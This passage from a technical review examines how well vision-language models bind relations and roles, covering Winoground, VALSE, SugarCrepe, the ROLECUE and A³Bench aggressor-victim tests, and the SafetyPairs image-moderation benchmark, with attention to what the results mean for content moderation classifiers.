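*Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (Bhattacharya, 2026) reports the best open result. A parser breaks each caption into triples of subject, relation and object. Qwen3-VL then picks out the triples it detects in the photograph and uses them to decide whether the caption fits. This raised the group score from 62.8% to 66.0%, a gain of 13 items out of 400. Even without the triples, the model scored far higher than its predecessors, so most of the progress since 2022 came from better models.

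Chance for the group score is 16.7%. Bhattacharya gives 6.3%, which is 25% of 25%, but this assumes that success on text and success on images are independent, when both depend on the same four image-caption scores. Weak models look less impressive against the correct figure. LLaVA-1.5's 27.5% is less than twice chance rather than more than four times.

A model can fail a Winoground item for reasons other than a binding error. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis that found 19.5% of the items require complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text. Some items are hard even for people. All ten crowdworkers accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both photographs in its item. The caption is meant for the photograph of a child holding the magnifying glass at their side, but the child in the other photograph also has one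 and is looking through it.

### Captions as bags of words

Winoground's 400 items are too few to measure particular kinds of relation precisely. In 2023 Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), with more than 50,000 test cases built from existing collections of annotated photographs. They concluded that contrastive models treat captions as bags of words, responding to which words are present and largely ignoring their order. Bhattacharya cites a case in which BLIP chose "the grass is eating the horse" over the correct caption with 81% confidence.

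CLIP's training loss shows why, as Lo argued, contrastive models have little reason to do better. For an image I with caption C, it is

−log [ exp(s(I, C)/τ) / Σ exp(s(I, C′)/τ) ],

where s is the match score, the sum runs over every caption C′ in the same training batch, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the model separates high scores from low ones. The loss is small when the right caption scores far above the others. If the others describe a bus stop and a wedding cake, the words "horse" and "grass" are enough to achieve that. Word order would matter only if the same batch contained a caption about grass eating a horse. Such captions are rare on the web.

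### Binding that is present in the vector but fails in matching

A model can behave as if captions were bags of words even when its vectors encode which properties belong to which object. Koishigarina and colleagues had used linear classifiers to read colour-shape pairings from CLIP's image vectors, although CLIP could not match the same images to the right captions. The same researchers investigated why in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026).

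They found that CLIP's vector for a scene with two objects is close to a sum of one vector per object:

v(red cube, blue sphere) ≈ u(red cube) + u(blue sphere).

CLIP's vector for a red cube contains u(red) + u(cube) and a remainder specific to the combination. Without the remainder, the pairing would be lost, as in any code that only adds up features. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the colour and shape parts from the image vectors, a classifier's accuracy at naming individual features fell from 94% to 5%, but its accuracy at identifying whole objects fell only from 96% to 85%. Subtracting the object vectors reduced whole-object accuracy to 1%.

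This explains how a classifier can read the pairing, but not why matching fails. To investigate the matching failure, Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of each object's colour and shape, then tested them on combinations absent from training. Classifiers generally identified individual features from the predicted image vectors with over 80% accuracy, but their accuracy on whole objects never exceeded 20%. CLIP's remainder for a red cube therefore doesn't seem to follow a simple rule that would also give the remainder for a green cube. If the image encoder and the text encoder each learn combinations case by case, nothing ensures that their vectors will match for a combination neither was trained on. Uselis and colleagues offer this as a likely explanation for the matching failure, but their experiments don't rule out others.

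They also showed that a contrastive model can learn to bind. They trained pairs of encoders from scratch on synthetic scenes with up to two objects and tested them on objects not seen in training. To generalise well, the encoders had to be trained on about half of the objects when there were 400 possible objects, and about 30% when there were 2,500 or more. The successful encoders combined features by something like multiplication, which gives each combination its own vector using a rule that also applies to new combinations.

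This result supports Lo's view that the geometry of these models permits binding, but it doesn't show how much data real photographs would require. In the main experiments, both encoders received scenes as lists of symbols, although Uselis and colleagues got similar results with encoders trained on pixels. All the objects were combinations of abstract features such as colour and shape, so none of the experiments tested agents and patients.

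As a baseline, a classifier could identify whole objects 71% of the time from the image vectors of an untrained network. Much of the information a classifier extracts from CLIP's vectors may therefore be detail that survives from the pixels rather than something CLIP learned to represent. The origin matters little for a moderation head trained on these vectors, as long as the information is there.

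### Wrong captions that give themselves away

"The grass is eating the horse" has another weakness as a test item. A language model could reject it without seeing the photograph, because grass doesn't eat horses. A model can do well on a benchmark full of such captions by knowing what is likely to be true, so a high score is weak evidence of visual ability.

*VALSE* (Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues, 2021) shows how well a model can do on such a benchmark without seeing the images. One of its tests pairs each of 949 photographs of actions with a correct caption and one that swaps the participants' roles, such as "A man shouts at a woman" and "A woman shouts at a man". GPT-2, a language model that saw only the captions and chose the more probable one, was right 76.9% of the time. CLIP, which also saw the photographs, scored 68.6%, the highest of the five vision-language models tested.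 Without the GPT-2 baseline, CLIP's score would look like a moderate ability to recognise who is doing what to whom.

Parcalabescu and colleagues had tried to prevent this by filtering the captions and having people check them. But verbs restrict who can plausibly do what to whom, so reversing the roles often produces a sentence such as "A ball throws a tennis player."

Hsieh and colleagues found a similar problem in ARO's wrong captions and built SugarCrepe to fix it. They had a language model write fluent wrong captions, which reduced the accuracy of text-only models to chance. According to the page for Stanford AIMS Lab's *SugarCrepe*, it has about 7,500 photographs, each with a right and a wrong caption, and the wrong captions are of seven types that add, replace or swap words.

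*Where Does Composition Break?* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026) reports that CLIP scores 81.0% on SugarCrepe, where guessing would give 50%. This is consistent with CLIP's 8% on Winoground because the overall SugarCrepe score is weak evidence about binding. Only the swap types of wrong caption rearrange what the right caption already mentions, while the others bring in a new object, attribute or relation. If the wrong caption adds a dog or replaces a cat with one, a model that can detect only which objects are present can reject it because there is no dog in the photograph. Gandhi and colleagues also note that SugarCrepe's wrong captions about relations were harder for models than those about objects or attributes.

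The plausibility shortcut is especially misleading for moderation, because a model that links the wine to the adult by default could do well on VALSE's role swaps and still miss the dinner picture that breaks the rule. Winoground is less vulnerable to this shortcut, because each caption is right for one photograph and wrong for the other, so a fixed preference between captions doesn't improve the score.

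### Training on hard negatives

Contrastive models may ignore word order because their training batches rarely include captions that differ only in word order. If so, one remedy is to add such captions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this by fine-tuning CLIP on captions with rearranged words. The resulting model, NegCLIP, did substantially better than CLIP on ARO. On SugarCrepe, where wrong captions are harder to spot from the text alone, NegCLIP scores 85.0%, four points above CLIP. CE-CLIP, a later model trained on hard negatives, scores 87.0%.

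Gandhi and colleagues asked what these gains consist of. They split long captions into short ones that each describe one thing, such as "There is a sofa in the image". They then made the same change to the long and the short caption, for example replacing "sofa" with "chair", and measured how often the model preferred the original. CLIP was right on 69.5% of the short captions and CE-CLIP on 72.6%. But on the full caption, CLIP lost 2.3% of this accuracy and CE-CLIP lost 3.7%. NegCLIP also did better than CLIP on the short captions and lost a larger share of its accuracy on the full ones. The higher benchmark scores evidently came in part from better recognition of individual things.

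These tests always replace one element with something absent from the scene and never swap two elements that are present. They therefore measure how well a model tracks details in a long caption, and a model could score perfectly without binding anything.

Most of this research concerned contrastive models. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) is a controlled study of models that generate text. It used 2,860 questions about spatial relations, attributes, counts and parts, each with one right answer and two hard negatives. A spatial question might ask where a person is relative to a car. Chodavarapu fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Idefics2-8B on about 2,000 of the questions and repeated each main run with three random seeds. To measure how well the models could answer from the text alone, Chodavarapu also gave them the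 test questions with a plain grey image in place of the photograph.

Tests with grey images revealed a flaw in the benchmark. Some questions about parts asked the model to choose, for example, between a statement that a man wears trousers and one that the trousers wear the man. Six models scored between 66% and 95% on 500 such questions without the photograph. With one wording of the prompt, all six scored higher without the photograph than with it. The shortcut that Parcalabescu and colleagues found in 2021 persisted in newer models and a newly made test.

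After fine-tuning, only LLaVA-NeXT improved clearly on the study's own test questions, by 6.9 points. Idefics2 hardly changed. LLaVA-1.5 rose from 48.5% to 51.1% with the photographs, which could be chance, and from 39.2% to 44.6% with grey images. On spatial questions, seeing the photograph raised LLaVA-1.5's score by 8.8 points before training but did not raise it afterwards. The model had learned regularities in the questions.

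The results were better on CV-Bench, which has different images and question writers. Chodavarapu asked each of its spatial questions twice, swapping the order of the two options, so that a model couldn't gain by favouring the first. Random guessing would score 50% on average.

| Model | Before training | Trained on all question types | Trained on spatial questions only | Trained on the other types only |
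|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.6% | 60.8% | 64.5% | 57.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 62.8% | 85.9% | 87.1% | 66.1% |
| Idefics2-8B | 63.8% | 69.8% | 68.7% | 66.1% |

Most of the gain for the two LLaVA models came from the spatial questions. Their accuracy with a blank image stayed near chance, so they were using the photographs. To check whether LLaVA-NeXT had merely learned what a few words look like, Chodavarapu trained it only on questions whose correct answer was "left" or "right". Its accuracy on questions about "above" and "below" still rose from 65.4% to 78.8%, about two-thirds of the gain from training on all the spatial questions.

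The skill didn't carry over well to another format. On VSR, where models judge whether a statement about a spatial relation is true or false, no model gained more than about three points. LLaVA-1.5's score fell by about three points when its training included the other question types, because it answered "true" too often.

The hard negatives were also probably not responsible for what the models learned. Chodavarapu trained LLaVA-1.5 on the right answers alone, without penalising the wrong ones, and it scored 51.3%, compared with 51.5% for the full method. LLaVA-1.5 gained little even from the full method, so the same comparison on LLaVA-NeXT would be more informative. On this evidence, a developer who wants a classifier to distinguish the drinker from the bystander should train it on questions about who is drinking, since questions about colours and counts are unlikely to teach it that.

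### From matching captions to classifying images

A safety classifier has to decide whether to flag a single image, usually by comparing a score with a threshold, rather than choose between two captions. Of Winoground's three measures, the group score is closest to this task. An item passes exactly when both right combinations score above both wrong ones, so some threshold separates them. The lightbulb example passes the text score and Zhu and colleagues' measure, but it has no such threshold, because any threshold that accepts the right combination at 0.31 also accepts the wrong one at 0.33.

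The group score compares two photographs to cancel out the model's general preference for one of them. A platform that receives a single photograph has no matched one to compare it with. The platform also needs one threshold for all images, while the group score allows a different threshold for each item, so even a high group score is an optimistic estimate of how well the model would work in moderation.

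In VALSE's role-swap test, ViLBERT ranked the correct caption above the incorrect one 68.3% of the time. But when judging whether a single caption fitted the photograph, it was right only 50.4% of the time, about what guessing would achieve.

The image score is the most relevant one for a filter that compares images with a fixed phrase, such as "a child drinking wine", because it also keeps the phrase the same while the photographs differ. By this measure, CLIP was right on 10.5% of items in 2022. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) lists image scores of 7.8% to 12.5% for three scoring tools built on CLIP. Such a filter is unlikely to separate the two dinner pictures reliably.

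Qwen3-VL's image score of 72.0% on Winoground suggests that current prompted VLMs can often tell which photograph fits a description of a relation. But Winoground supplies the description. A prompted VLM used as a guard model faces a different difficulty, because it has to find the relevant relation and policy clause by itself.

Training that improves a model's use of relations can also shift its threshold for saying yes. After the fine-tuning that helped LLaVA-1.5 with spatial questions, the model answered yes more often when Chodavarapu asked whether an object was in a picture. On the hardest set of these questions, the share of yes answers rose from 43% to 62%. The model recognised about 14 percentage points more of the objects that were present, but the share of its yes answers that were correct fell by 15 points. A moderation team that trained a classifier this way would have to reset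 its threshold, or the classifier might flag weapons and bottles that aren't there.

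## Tests of who did what to whom in images and violent video

Most compositional benchmarks test colours, positions and everyday actions, but moderation rules more often depend on who harms whom. Two studies from November 2026 tested whether models can tell the agent of an action from the patient, and their results seem to conflict. Small open models nearly always named the agent in still pictures in one study, but two of the same models identified the aggressor in violent clips only about half the time in the other.

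### Separate questions about the image and the sentence

*ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026) uses 192 generated images of two people, one in a red shirt and one in a blue shirt. In each image, one person does one of 12 actions to the other, such as pushing, feeding or carrying. For each action, the agent wears red as often as blue and stands on the left as often as on the right. A model therefore gains nothing by guessing from colour, position or plausibility. By contrast, GPT-2 could judge many of Parcalabescu and colleagues' role-swapped captions without the photographs.

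The models answered three kinds of question. For the image question, they had to identify the person performing the action in an image. For the sentence question, they had to do the same from a sentence alone. For the matching question, they had to judge whether a sentence correctly described who was doing the action in an image. The sentences were in six languages, and half named the patient (the person acted on) first, as in "Blue is pushed by red." A model that treats the first person named as the agent will misread those.

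Suppose an image shows red pushing blue, and a model wrongly rejects the sentence "Blue is pushed by red." The model is also asked, in separate questions, who is pushing in the image and who is pushing in the sentence. If it answers "blue" for the image, it misread the image. If it answers "red" for the image but "blue" for the sentence, it misread the sentence. If it answers "red" both times, it read both correctly but failed to match them. To measure this last failure, Abtahi and Maksud compared each model's two answers outside the model, then subtracted the model's own matching accuracy from the accuracy of that comparison.

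Seven of the eight main models named the agent correctly in 96 to 100% of the images. The eighth, InternVL3.5-8B, scored 91.7%. It missed 16 images, including 15 of the 16 that showed one person chasing another, which is far more than guessing would explain. It may have taken the runner in front to be the agent. Both people in a still picture of a chase are running, so posture gives little indication of who is chasing. Abtahi and Maksud left chase images out of the main matching results for the four models that did badly on them.

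The matching question was much harder for some models:

| Model and sentences | Image question | Sentence question | Matching question |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B, Japanese, patient first | 99.4% | 100% | 54.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, Turkish, agent first | 99.4% | 100% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Japanese, agent first | 99.0% | 100% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, German, patient first | 99.4% | 36.4% | 18.8% |
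| MiniCPM-V-4.5, German, patient first | 100% | 15.6% | 6.8% |

The last two models had trouble with the language. MiniCPM scored 6.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it seems to have consistently taken the first person named to be the agent. The models in the first three rows, however, answered both separate questions almost perfectly. InternVL3.5-8B's gap of 44.9 points on the Japanese sentences was the largest that Abtahi and Maksud reported.

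Much of that gap came from a tendency to answer "yes". InternVL3.5-8B accepted 99.4% of the sentences that matched the image and 90.3% of those that reversed the roles. The researchers had asked every question twice with the answer letters swapped to control for a preference between the letters. Averaging the two versions cancels that preference, but not a general preference for "yes".

When Abtahi and Maksud chose a new threshold using the other ten actions, InternVL3.5-8B's average accuracy on the held-out action rose from 54.5% to 87.8%, closing about three-quarters of the gap. The model's scores evidently contained information about the roles that was lost at the default threshold. If a moderation team used the model at that default threshold to flag images that match a sentence in a policy, the model would catch nearly every violation but also flag nine in ten role-reversed images. Using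 labelled examples to choose a new threshold could prevent many of these false flags.

Larger models mostly solved the task. Qwen3-VL-32B was nearly perfect, and InternVL3.5-38B scored at least 90% on patient-first sentences in every language. None of the ten largest gaps involved English, so the study is weaker evidence of how models would apply a policy written in English.

The separate questions can also mislead. Qwen3-VL-8B got only 16.7% of the English passives right when it saw the sentence alone, but it did much better at matching the same kind of sentence to an image. Its low score on the sentence question doesn't show that it couldn't use the sentence.

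### Three levels of question about violent video

*A³Bench* (Baker, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify who did what to whom in real footage. Its 2,683 clips last about six seconds each and come from social media and two existing collections of crime and fight videos. Aggression appears in 2,234 of the clips and not in the other 449. Annotators chose the action from 17 categories, such as punching or kicking, and described the aggressor, victim and bystanders mainly by their clothing. The researchers turned these annotations into 15,004 multiple-choice questions.

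| Level | What the model has to identify | Average accuracy | Qwen3-VL-8B, the best overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | One fact, such as the action, the victim or a given person's role | 44.1% | 51.1% |
| Compound | Two facts together, such as the action and its victim | 35.5% | 46.7% |
| Detailed | The aggressor, action and victim together | 27.3% | 35.2% |

The averages cover 17 configurations of 15 models because InternVL3.5-8B appears with three different prompts. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 47.0% overall. Each question had four to eight options, so guessing would score between 12.5% and 25%.

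Many of the wrong options came from the same clip as the right answer. A question about the aggressor might offer the victim and a bystander as wrong options, and a detailed question might offer the right people and action with the roles reversed. On basic questions, most models had more trouble rejecting role reversals than rejecting people or actions from other clips. The models could often identify the people in a clip but not each person's role.

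Baker and colleagues attribute the fall from 44.1% to 27.3% to a failure to bind actions to people, but the fall alone doesn't establish that. A detailed question requires three facts instead of one, so a model that recognises each fact unreliably will score lower even if it never confuses who did what to whom.

Tests without video also cast doubt on the lowest scores, because two models did better on the detailed questions when they had only the text. VideoLLaMA3-7B answered 33.4% correctly without the clips and 21.4% with them, while LLaVA-Video-7B fell from 24.8% to 13.1%. Seeing the people may have led both models to choose options that put the right people in the wrong roles.

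Of 170 answers from 34 people, 83.5% were correct. Assuming the answers were independent, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 78 to 89%, and even 78% is far above any model's score. But the human sample is too small to measure the gap between people and models at each level, because only 36 of the answers were to detailed questions.

### The bias towards the aggressor role

When Baker and colleagues asked what role a particular person played, the models labelled 37% of victims and 32% of bystanders as aggressors. Each question had at least four options, so guessing would produce a rate of about 25% or less. Involvement in the fight could explain the errors about victims, but not those about bystanders, who may only have been standing nearby. Baker and colleagues suggest that models treat being close to the action, or being easy to notice, as evidence of aggression.

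Some clips came with separate questions about the aggressor and the victim. On average, models got both right in 22% of these clips and both wrong in 31%. They identified only the aggressor in 28% and only the victim in 19%.

Models identified the victim correctly 44% of the time (22 out of 50) when they had identified the aggressor correctly, and 38% of the time (19 out of 50) when they had not. A consistent account of the scene should produce a bigger difference, because correctly identifying the aggressor rules that person out as the victim. The models seem to have answered each question separately.

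Gender stereotypes may also have affected the answers. Models identified female victims more often than male victims (51.3% vs. 40.1%), but identified female and male aggressors at almost the same rate (47.8% and 48.5%). A tendency to label the woman in a fight as the victim would produce the first difference, but it should also make female aggressors harder to identify than male ones.

In *ActionLens*, Faure, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured confusion between people more directly, using film clips. They put a red box around one person and a blue box around another, then asked models what the person in the blue box was doing. One of the three wrong options was always the other person's action. If models chose among the wrong options at random, they would pick that one in a third of their errors. Thirteen of the 16 models picked it more often than that.

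LLaVA-Video-7B gave the right action 34% of the time and the other person's action another 34% of the time, which was 52% of its errors. It favoured the two actions that were in the clip but did no better than chance at matching them to the right person, as would a classifier with only an object list. Qwen3.5-27B gave the right action 68% of the time and the other person's about 15% of the time, so it clearly had information about who was doing what.

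### Finding violence without finding the aggressor

A model can recognise violence well without being able to identify who is responsible for it. In *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?*, Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke (2026) gave one audio-visual model 799 clips from XD-Violence, a collection taken largely from films, news and online video. For each clip, they asked the model whether a security operator would need to look at it because it showed violence or danger.

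The model achieved an F1 score of 0.968. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged clips that are actually violent:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Flagging every clip would give an F1 score of 0.77, because 499 of the 799 clips are violent. If the model's precision and recall were equal, it missed about 16 violent clips and wrongly flagged about 16 of the 300 normal ones. The test did not require it to identify who attacked whom.

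These clips were probably easier to sort than much of what a platform receives. Mokhtari and colleagues had two people judge a sample of 120 clips. Most were clear-cut, and the few difficult ones included threatening stares and an exploding whale. Sound also helped, with one annotator relying on sound or speech for 86% of the clips they thought needed attention and the other for 94%.

Models did much worse on the harmless clips in A³Bench. Baker and colleagues asked four models to describe how socially appropriate the action in each clip was, and counted how often the answer fitted the label. Expressed as moderation error rates, the results were:

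| Model | Recall on aggressive clips | False-positive rate on harmless clips |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.8% | 59.1% |
| InternVL3-9B | 78.5% | 44.7% |
| Ovis2.5-9B | 78.2% | 39.1% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 61.0% | 34.5% |

Qwen3-VL-8B flagged the most aggression partly because it also flagged aggression or misconduct in most of the harmless clips. The wording of the test may exaggerate this tendency, since behaviour can be inappropriate without being aggressive.

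Three of the four models did better on harmless clips when the question was multiple choice and could include an option such as "no aggressive action is taking place", although InternVL3-9B improved by less than two points. The fourth, InternVL2.5-8B, did worse. Ovis2.5-9B answered 74.5% of the questions about harmless clips correctly, compared with 41.8% for aggressive clips. So models that describe a harmless clip as misconduct can sometimes answer correctly when the prompt includes a harmless option. A moderation team could test whether adding a "no violation" option reduces false alarms.

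### Prompts that set out the roles as a graph

Baker and colleagues tried to reduce role errors with a prompt that lays out the reasoning as a graph. The model first lists the people and marks whether each is in physical contact with someone else. It then labels those without contact as bystanders, those who initiate the aggressive act as aggressors, and those who receive it as victims. It names the action only after assigning these roles.

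Overall accuracy rose for five of the six models tested. Ovis2.5-9B gained the most, from 43.2% to 50.3%, and Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 47.0% to 50.7%. GPT-5.1 fell slightly, from 41.3% to 40.5%. The average gain was 2.8 percentage points.

With the graph, all six models, including GPT-5.1, improved on detailed questions, by an average of 7.4 points. On basic questions the average gain was only 0.8 points, and two models got worse. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 4.6 points on basic questions but gained 11.1 on detailed ones. The graph appears to help mainly when a model has to put a whole event together.

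Role instructions had the opposite effect in Abtahi and Maksud's study. When prompts told models to identify the agent in the image and in the sentence and then compare the two, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on Japanese agent-first sentences fell from 62.5% to 54.2%. Neither study's prompt let the model write out its steps, so that can't explain the difference. The results probably differed because Qwen3-VL-8B could already identify the agent in both the image and the sentence, so the instructions added nothing. The models in A³Bench were confusing the roles, and the graph prompt also gave them definitions and worked examples.

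Letting models reason at length had mixed results too. A step-by-step prompt raised InternVL3.5-8B's overall accuracy on A³Bench from 41.1% to 43.9%. But the version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason before answering scored 39.4%, below the ordinary version's 47.0%. Faure and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting didn't improve accuracy on their questions and sometimes sharply reduced it when two people were interacting.

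The graph would need changes before a moderation team could use it, because it classifies anyone who isn't physically touching another person as a bystander. If a robber pointed a gun at a cashier across a shop counter, both would be classified as bystanders.

### Why pictures and video give such different results

Both tests included Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly identified the agent in 99.0% of the still images but the aggressor in only 53.1% of the relevant questions about video. InternVL3.5-8B scored 91.7% and 53.9%. Differences in model size or age can't explain these gaps, because each gap is between the same model's scores on the two tests.

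The number of answer options explains only a little of the gap between the still images and the aggressor questions. If a is a model's accuracy and c is the accuracy expected from guessing, (a − c)/(1 − c) roughly estimates how often the model answered correctly without guessing. For Qwen3-VL-8B, this estimate is 98% on the still images, which had two options. On the aggressor questions, it is 37% if there were four options and 46% if there were eight.

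Motion matters more. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 40.9% overall on A³Bench with only the middle frame of each clip, and 51.3% with 16 frames. The main results used eight frames, about one every 0.7 seconds, and someone can throw a punch between two frames. The best score Baker and colleagues report, 47.0%, is therefore partly a result of how they sampled the video. But most models in the *ActionLens* frame tests stopped improving at 8 to 16 frames, so adding more would probably not close the gap with people.

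The remaining difference is mostly in the scenes. The generated images show two people in contrasting shirts performing a recognisable action. Real fights involve crowds, poor lighting and people blocking one another from view, and the question may refer to someone only as a "person in a dark jacket". Annotators chose different descriptions for the same person in about 20% of the cases that Baker and colleagues cross-checked, but disagreed about who attacked whom in fewer than 5%.

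Faure and colleagues drew boxes that followed people through the clip, which largely removed the problem of finding the right person. Qwen3-VL-8B still chose the right action only 57.4% of the time. It picked the other person's action in about 12% of its answers, a minority of its errors, and often failed to recognise the action at all. Baker and colleagues similarly found that models identified the right person but the wrong action in 26% of cases, and the right action but the wrong person in 17%. Low scores on video therefore reflect weak action recognition as well as binding errors.

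Having more people in the scene adds to the difficulty. Faure and colleagues also replaced the boxes with descriptions such as "second person from the left" in questions about how two people were interacting. Accuracy fell by 0.8 to 4.1 points when the scene had two people and by 8.1 to 13.1 points when it had four.

Larger and newer models would probably do better on A³Bench, but how much better is unclear. Baker and colleagues didn't test Qwen3-VL-32B or InternVL3.5-38B, the two strongest open models at matching images to sentences. On the *ActionLens* questions about what a particular person was doing, each scored about seven points higher than its 8B version. But a larger model doesn't always outperform a smaller one from another family. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an older model that Baker and colleagues ran in compressed form, scored below Qwen3-VL-8B.

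GPT-5.2, one of the newer closed models, answered 76.0% of a sample of these *ActionLens* questions correctly, compared with 92.4% for people. GPT-5.1, the only closed model in A³Bench, dates from 2025, so its score of 41.3% is a poor estimate of what the best current systems can do.

### Which rules depend on roles

A classifier can apply many rules about violence without identifying the aggressor. For example, an April 2024 version of YouTube's rules prohibited videos of real schoolyard fights between minors, and of brawls that weren't part of professional or professionally supervised sport. A classifier has to recognise the fight, the ages of those involved and whether they are only playing, but it doesn't have to determine who threw the first punch.

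The exceptions in YouTube's *Violent or graphic content policies* don't depend on roles either. YouTube may allow violent footage that is educational or documentary if that context appears in the video's own images or audio. A good violence detector can therefore handle much of the enforcement of these rules, and the aggressor bias has little effect.

Roles are essential when a rule protects one party. Enforcing a rule against showing adults abusing children requires distinguishing a teacher hitting a pupil from a pupil hitting a teacher. A classifier that mistakes victims for aggressors would miss some violations and cause more wrongful removals.

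Some rules about text also depend on roles in the footage. Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* policy covers claims that someone is only pretending to be a victim of a violent event. Suppose a user posts a video of an attack with the comment "the man in the grey coat is an actor". The comment falls under that rule if the man in the grey coat is the one who was attacked, so a classifier that can detect the attack but not who was attacked can't determine whether the rule applies.

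## Image safety classifiers tested on near-identical pairs

A classifier that mistakes victims for aggressors could still score well on the usual tests of image moderation, because those tests don't hold a picture's contents constant. Since 2025, researchers have also tested classifiers on pairs of nearly identical images, one that breaks a policy and one that doesn't, which shows whether a classifier responds to the small detail that determines a violation. Almost all of these pairs differ in an object rather than a relation, so they provide only indirect evidence about relational harm.

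### What a label for a whole image can show

Qu and colleagues collected the images in UnsafeBench by searching a collection of web photographs and a gallery of AI-generated pictures for 158 keywords. The keywords came from OpenAI's definitions of 11 kinds of unsafe image, such as hate, violence and self-harm, and from further examples suggested by a language model. Three of the researchers labelled the 12,932 results, which left 10,146 usable images, 4,048 of them unsafe.

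Each label covers a whole image, so a correct verdict doesn't show what in the image led to it. Wrong verdicts are also hard to interpret. Qu and colleagues found 58 hateful images that both GPT-4V and Q16 had passed as safe, some of them with swastika tattoos. The models may have missed the tattoos, or recognised them but not counted them as hateful. Comparing verdicts on the same photograph with and without the tattoo would at least show whether the tattoo affected the verdict.

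Scores on UnsafeBench also depend heavily on the prompt's wording. GPT-4V's overall F1 ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 across three prompts. *SingGuard* (SingGuard Team, Ant Group, 2026) reported 0.54 for the much newer GPT-5.1 and 0.84 for the guard model GuardReasoner-VL. Flagging every image would score about 0.57 if the test images include the same share of unsafe images as the full set. GPT-5.1 is unlikely to be worse than GPT-4V at recognising image content, so its low score probably reflects a different boundary between safe and unsafe images.

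*LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) added more detail to the labels. Its dataset has 5,466 samples, 824 of them for testing. People gave each image a safety rating and one of nine categories, and a model that was given the rating wrote a rationale. The rationale therefore explains the label, but it can't show why a classifier reached its verdict.

Some LlavaGuard samples repeat an unsafe image with a policy that permits its category, so the correct answer becomes "safe". Because only the policy changes, these samples test whether a classifier follows it. LlavaGuard's test images are still in use, for example in *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026).

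### Turning an unsafe photograph into a pair

*SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) pairs LlavaGuard's unsafe photographs with safe versions made by editing them. GPT-4o received a caption, the policy and the rationale, and wrote a short instruction for the smallest edit that would make the picture safe. In one example from the prompt, a child in a classroom holds a lit cigarette, and the edit replaces the cigarette with a pencil.

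The image editor FLUX.1 Kontext carried out each instruction four times with different random seeds. GPT-4o then answered about five yes-or-no questions on each result. Some, such as "Is the child holding a pencil?", checked the edit, and others checked whether the rest of the picture had stayed the same. If every version failed, GPT-4o wrote another instruction, up to three in all.

The automatic check rejected 72% of the edits. The researchers reviewed the rest and rejected 23% of them, leaving about one edit in five, or 1,510 pairs. Helbling and colleagues edited only from unsafe to safe, because most unsafe pictures have one thing wrong with them and changing it produced more realistic images. This also avoided creating new harmful pictures.

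### What the models got wrong

Helbling and colleagues gave eight general-purpose VLMs one image at a time with a written policy. They ran the same test on a balanced set of ordinary LlavaGuard images. The false-positive rates below follow from the accuracy and recall they reported. When half the images are safe,

false-positive rate = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy.

In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary LlavaGuard images and the second is for the pairs.

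| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 75.3 / 73.0 | 69.9 / 64.2 | 19.3 / 18.2 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 70.9 / 67.0 | 55.3 / 47.0 | 13.5 / 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B) | 72.9 / 69.9 | 67.4 / 61.7 | 21.6 / 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 66.9 / 63.2 | 44.5 / 37.0 | 10.7 / 10.6 |
| InternVL3 (8B) | 67.9 / 64.3 | 46.8 / 37.1 | 11.0 / 8.5 |
| InternVL3 (14B) | 62.5 / 57.9 | 31.6 / 20.9 | 6.6 / 5.1 |
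| LLaVA 1.5 (7B) | 67.3 / 67.1 | 51.2 / 43.6 | 16.6 / 9.4 |
| GPT-4o | 68.1 / 63.1 | 46.2 / 39.2 | 10.0 / 13.0 |

No model exceeded 76% accuracy, although the policy contained everything needed to classify the images. Helbling and colleagues describe accuracy as about five points lower on pairs than on ordinary images, but in their own figures the drop ranges from 0.2 to 5.0 points and averages 3.3.

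Accuracy dropped mainly because the models caught fewer of the unsafe images, which are unedited LlavaGuard photographs. The edited images don't explain this drop, since six of the eight models had a lower false-positive rate on them than on ordinary safe images, and only GPT-4o's rate rose noticeably. The models saw each image separately, so having a near-identical partner can't have made the unsafe photographs harder to classify. They were probably harder because of how they were selected. An editor can make a photograph safe with one small change only if the harm lies in a small detail, and models miss small details more often.

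The pairs better show how much the models respond to the edit. A classifier that ignored the edited detail would flag the unsafe and safe images equally often, just as a classifier that used only a list of objects could not distinguish images that differ only in how those objects are related. Every model responded to the edits, but some responded weakly. The gap between recall and the false-positive rate was 46 points for Gemma 3 (4B) but only 16 for InternVL3 (14B).

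The most common error was to call both images in a pair safe. Calling both unsafe was the next most common, and swapping the two labels was the least common. GPT-4o, for example, called 60.8% of the unsafe images safe and 13.0% of the safe images unsafe, so it must have called both images safe in at least 47.8% of the pairs.

Some errors depend on how readily a model flags images in general. In all three model families with two sizes, the larger model was less accurate because it flagged far fewer unsafe images. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also raise more false alarms. Helbling and colleagues also compared four open models across many thresholds, and the pairs remained harder to classify than ordinary images. But that comparison uses the same selected photographs, so it doesn't show that having a near-identical partner made an image harder to classify.

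### Similar vectors and training on pairs

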